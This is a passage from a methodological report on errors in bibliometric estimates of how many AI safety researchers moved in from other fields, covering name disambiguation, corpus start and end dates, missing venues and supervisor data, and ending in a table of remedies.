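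The average scores may also understate the error rate for converts. Subramanian and colleagues removed one type of information at a time from their model. The score fell most, by about two points each time, when they removed the similarity of papers' content, authors' institutions or the frequency of names. When a convert changes employer as well as topic, the model therefore loses two of its three most useful types of information.

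DBLP uses both software and staff checks to match papers to authors. Kim (2018), in *Evaluating Author Name Disambiguation for Digital Libraries*, found that its precision and recall were around 0.90 or above, but that it was weaker at separating people with the same name. When staff suspect that a profile mixes several people, they look for groups of papers with no co-authors in common. A researcher who changed labs while moving into AI safety could have the same pattern, although someone checking the record may notice that the groups belong to one person.

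### Chinese and Korean names

*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why Chinese names are hard to tell apart. The 100 most common family names cover about 87% of the population. International databases also usually store names in Pinyin, which writes Chinese sounds in Latin letters, so different names can look identical. In a set of Chinese physics papers, 81,177 distinct names in characters became 68,601 in Pinyin.

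Simple matching rules make many mistakes with Asian surnames. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) reports that people with these surnames were 17% of the authors in a set of biology papers, but 62% to 69% of the authors misidentified by matching initials. Kim and Owen-Smith also found that matching by initials often failed for Chinese and Korean names.

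Better methods reduce the problem. Kim and Owen-Smith tested a system that also compares co-authors, institutions and subjects, and its precision was above 0.99 for every group of names, including Chinese and Korean ones. However, they checked it against ORCID records, where Asian names are under-represented. Semantic Scholar's old system scored 53% and the new model 71% on one of the test sets that Subramanian and colleagues used, in which most of the names are Chinese.

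The evidence on commercial databases is mixed. Zhao and Chen examined the identifiers of Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, and found 40 that several people shared in the Chinese sample, 5 in the American one and 171 in the European one. They do not explain the European figure.

If merging is more common for Chinese names, it could create a false difference between countries. Suppose that half of all safety authors in both China and the United States are converts, and that 15% of converts in each country have split records. If merging affects 20% of field-trained researchers in China and 5% in the United States, the measured share of converts would be 52.5% in China and 45% in the United States.

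#### Checking the profiles

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) describes checking results by repeating the analysis without people who have common Chinese or Korean surnames. For AI safety, this analysis would exclude too many authors to serve as the main estimate, since Chinese institutions contribute to a large share of papers at the leading conferences, but it would be useful as a second estimate.

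A study can also look for implausible records. Porter excluded profiles with more than 40 institutions and repeated the analysis with a limit of 20. A researcher who seems to be their own co-author is another warning sign, because two profiles on the same paper cannot belong to one person.

Split profiles are harder to repair. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, searched OpenAlex for profiles with the same name, compared their co-authors, institutions and ORCID records, and merged 14 pairs by hand. It left out one profile for Long Chen because it already mixed several people, with more than 490 works from over 120 institutions. This method would miss many converts with split profiles, since someone who has changed topic, employer and collaborators has few links between the two profiles. For those people, a CV or personal website is better evidence.

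### A corpus that starts too late

Left truncation is the loss of everything an author published before the corpus begins. The AI Safety Research Tracker's corpus starts in 2019, and Roytburg and Miller's starts in 2020. A researcher who left computer vision for safety in 2016 would have only safety papers in either corpus, and so would look field-trained.

The table shows how the start date affects three researchers who each publish one paper a year. A researcher counts as a convert if they published at least three non-safety papers before their first safety paper.

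| Career | Corpus from 2010 | Corpus from 2019 | Corpus from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision 2010–2015, safety from 2016 | Convert | Field-trained | Field-trained |
| Vision 2014–2021, safety from 2022 | Convert | Convert | Unclassified, with two vision papers |
| Safety from 2021 | Field-trained | Field-trained | Field-trained |

Few people can have moved into safety before 2019, because the Tracker found only nine safety papers at its three conferences that year. But many of them have had time to become lab heads, so the error is probably largest in a study of last authors.

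A late start can also create a false trend. In a corpus that begins in 2019, an author who publishes one paper a year cannot have three earlier papers until 2022. The convert share would therefore start near zero and rise, even if the true share never changed. A study can avoid this by looking back over the same number of years for every author. With a five-year period and a 2019 start, the first usable year would be 2024.

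The alternative is to download each safety author's full publication list. This removes most of the truncation but makes merging worse, because a list that covers every subject and decade is more likely to include papers by other people with the same name.

### Authors who have only just arrived

The corpus's end date causes a different error. Someone whose first safety paper appeared this year would count as an occasional author for now, because they have had little time to write another.

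The error is larger when the number of converts arriving each year grows quickly. Suppose every convert eventually writes a second safety paper, with a 40% chance in each year after the first. At the end of 2026, 78% of the converts who arrived in 2023 would have two papers, compared with 64% of those from 2024, 40% of those from 2025 and none from 2026. If arrivals had grown in step with the Tracker's paper counts, only 28% of all converts since 2023 would qualify, compared with 46% if arrivals had stayed the same each year.

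The effect on the convert share depends on the rule for field-trained researchers. If a student counts as field-trained after one safety paper but a professor needs two to count as a convert, the share will be too low. If both need two, the error is smaller and could make the share too high instead, because a professor with several students can usually publish a second paper sooner.

The solution is to follow every author for the same length of time. Researchers could check whether each author published a second safety paper within two years of the first, and report results only for authors whose first appeared by 2024.

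### Work that never reaches a conference

Conference corpora leave out much of the writing on safety, including forum posts, reports on company websites and most preprints. Roytburg and Miller included workshop papers only if they appeared in published proceedings, which many workshops do not have.

Leaving out forum posts can make a researcher who began in AI safety look like one who moved into it. Suppose someone posts alignment research on LessWrong from 2020 to 2022 and then starts a doctorate. Their first conference paper, in 2023, is on making language models run faster, and their next two, in 2024 and 2025, are on interpretability. A study using only conference records would class this person as a machine learning researcher who moved into safety. Requiring three non-safety papers before the first safety paper would prevent the mistake. If the first conference paper had been on safety,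 the study would class the person correctly but date their start in safety three years late.

Missing venues can also hide researchers who have moved into AI safety. A vision professor with one conference paper on safety and four safety preprints would look like an occasional safety author.

#### Adding preprints from known safety researchers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh faced this gap when they built the corpus for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences, which gave 1,775 papers. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended their earlier collection with work from 35 labs and individual researchers named in surveys of the field, including preprints from their websites. By July 2025, the collection had grown from 383 papers to 1,780, so roughly four in five probably came from those labs and researchers.

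This was a reasonable way to compare the subjects of the two fields, but it favours people already known for safety, which would bias an estimate of the share of converts. The collection is also more complete for the people on the list, so they would pass a test for repeated publication more easily than others.

Both effects probably make the measured share of converts too low, although some of the best-known safety researchers are converts. A study could avoid this bias by searching preprints by topic or by collecting the preprints of a random sample of conference authors.

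#### Unpublished company work

Research that companies keep private causes two kinds of error. Engineers with no earlier papers look as if they started their careers in AI safety, while researchers whose employers release only their safety work can look as if they switched to it. Employment dates in OpenReview profiles or CVs can reveal the first error, but the second is harder to detect because job titles seldom show how people divide their time.

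### Who trained the first author

Papers also don't show whether a first author learned the subject in an established safety group or from a supervisor who had just changed topic. Either way, a student whose first papers are on safety counts as field-trained. The convert share could therefore be low even if converts had supervised all the students and so accounted for much of the field's growth.

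OpenReview profiles can name a person's adviser, so a study could check whether the adviser published on safety before the student started. But Jurgens could identify the adviser's record for only about 30% of the doctoral students he studied. If 40% of those advisers had worked on safety, the share of all students whose advisers had done so could be anywhere from 12% to 82%, depending on the missing records.

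If a student's adviser is not recorded, the last author on the student's first paper could serve as a substitute. This would work less well for students from fellowship programmes, where the last author may be a mentor who supervised them for only a few months.

### Direction and remedy for each error

| Error | Effect on the convert share | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in one profile | Usually too high | Check profiles with many institutions, and repeat the analysis without the most common names |
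| One person in several profiles | Too low | Compare profiles with the same name, and check a sample against CVs |
| Corpus starts too late | Too low, especially in early years | Use an earlier start and the same look-back period for every author |
| New authors have had no time to publish again | Too low if only converts need a second paper | Allow everyone the same time, and leave out the latest arrivals |
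| Forum posts, workshops and preprints missing | Too high for forum-trained researchers, too low for converts who mostly post preprints | Add this work by searching for topics |
| Papers chosen from known safety labs and people | Probably too low | Collect preprints for a random sample of authors |
| Company work unpublished | Either direction | Check employment histories, which give only a partial answer |
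| Supervisor unknown | None, but the origin of field-trained researchers stays hidden | Use OpenReview adviser fields, and report how many are missing |
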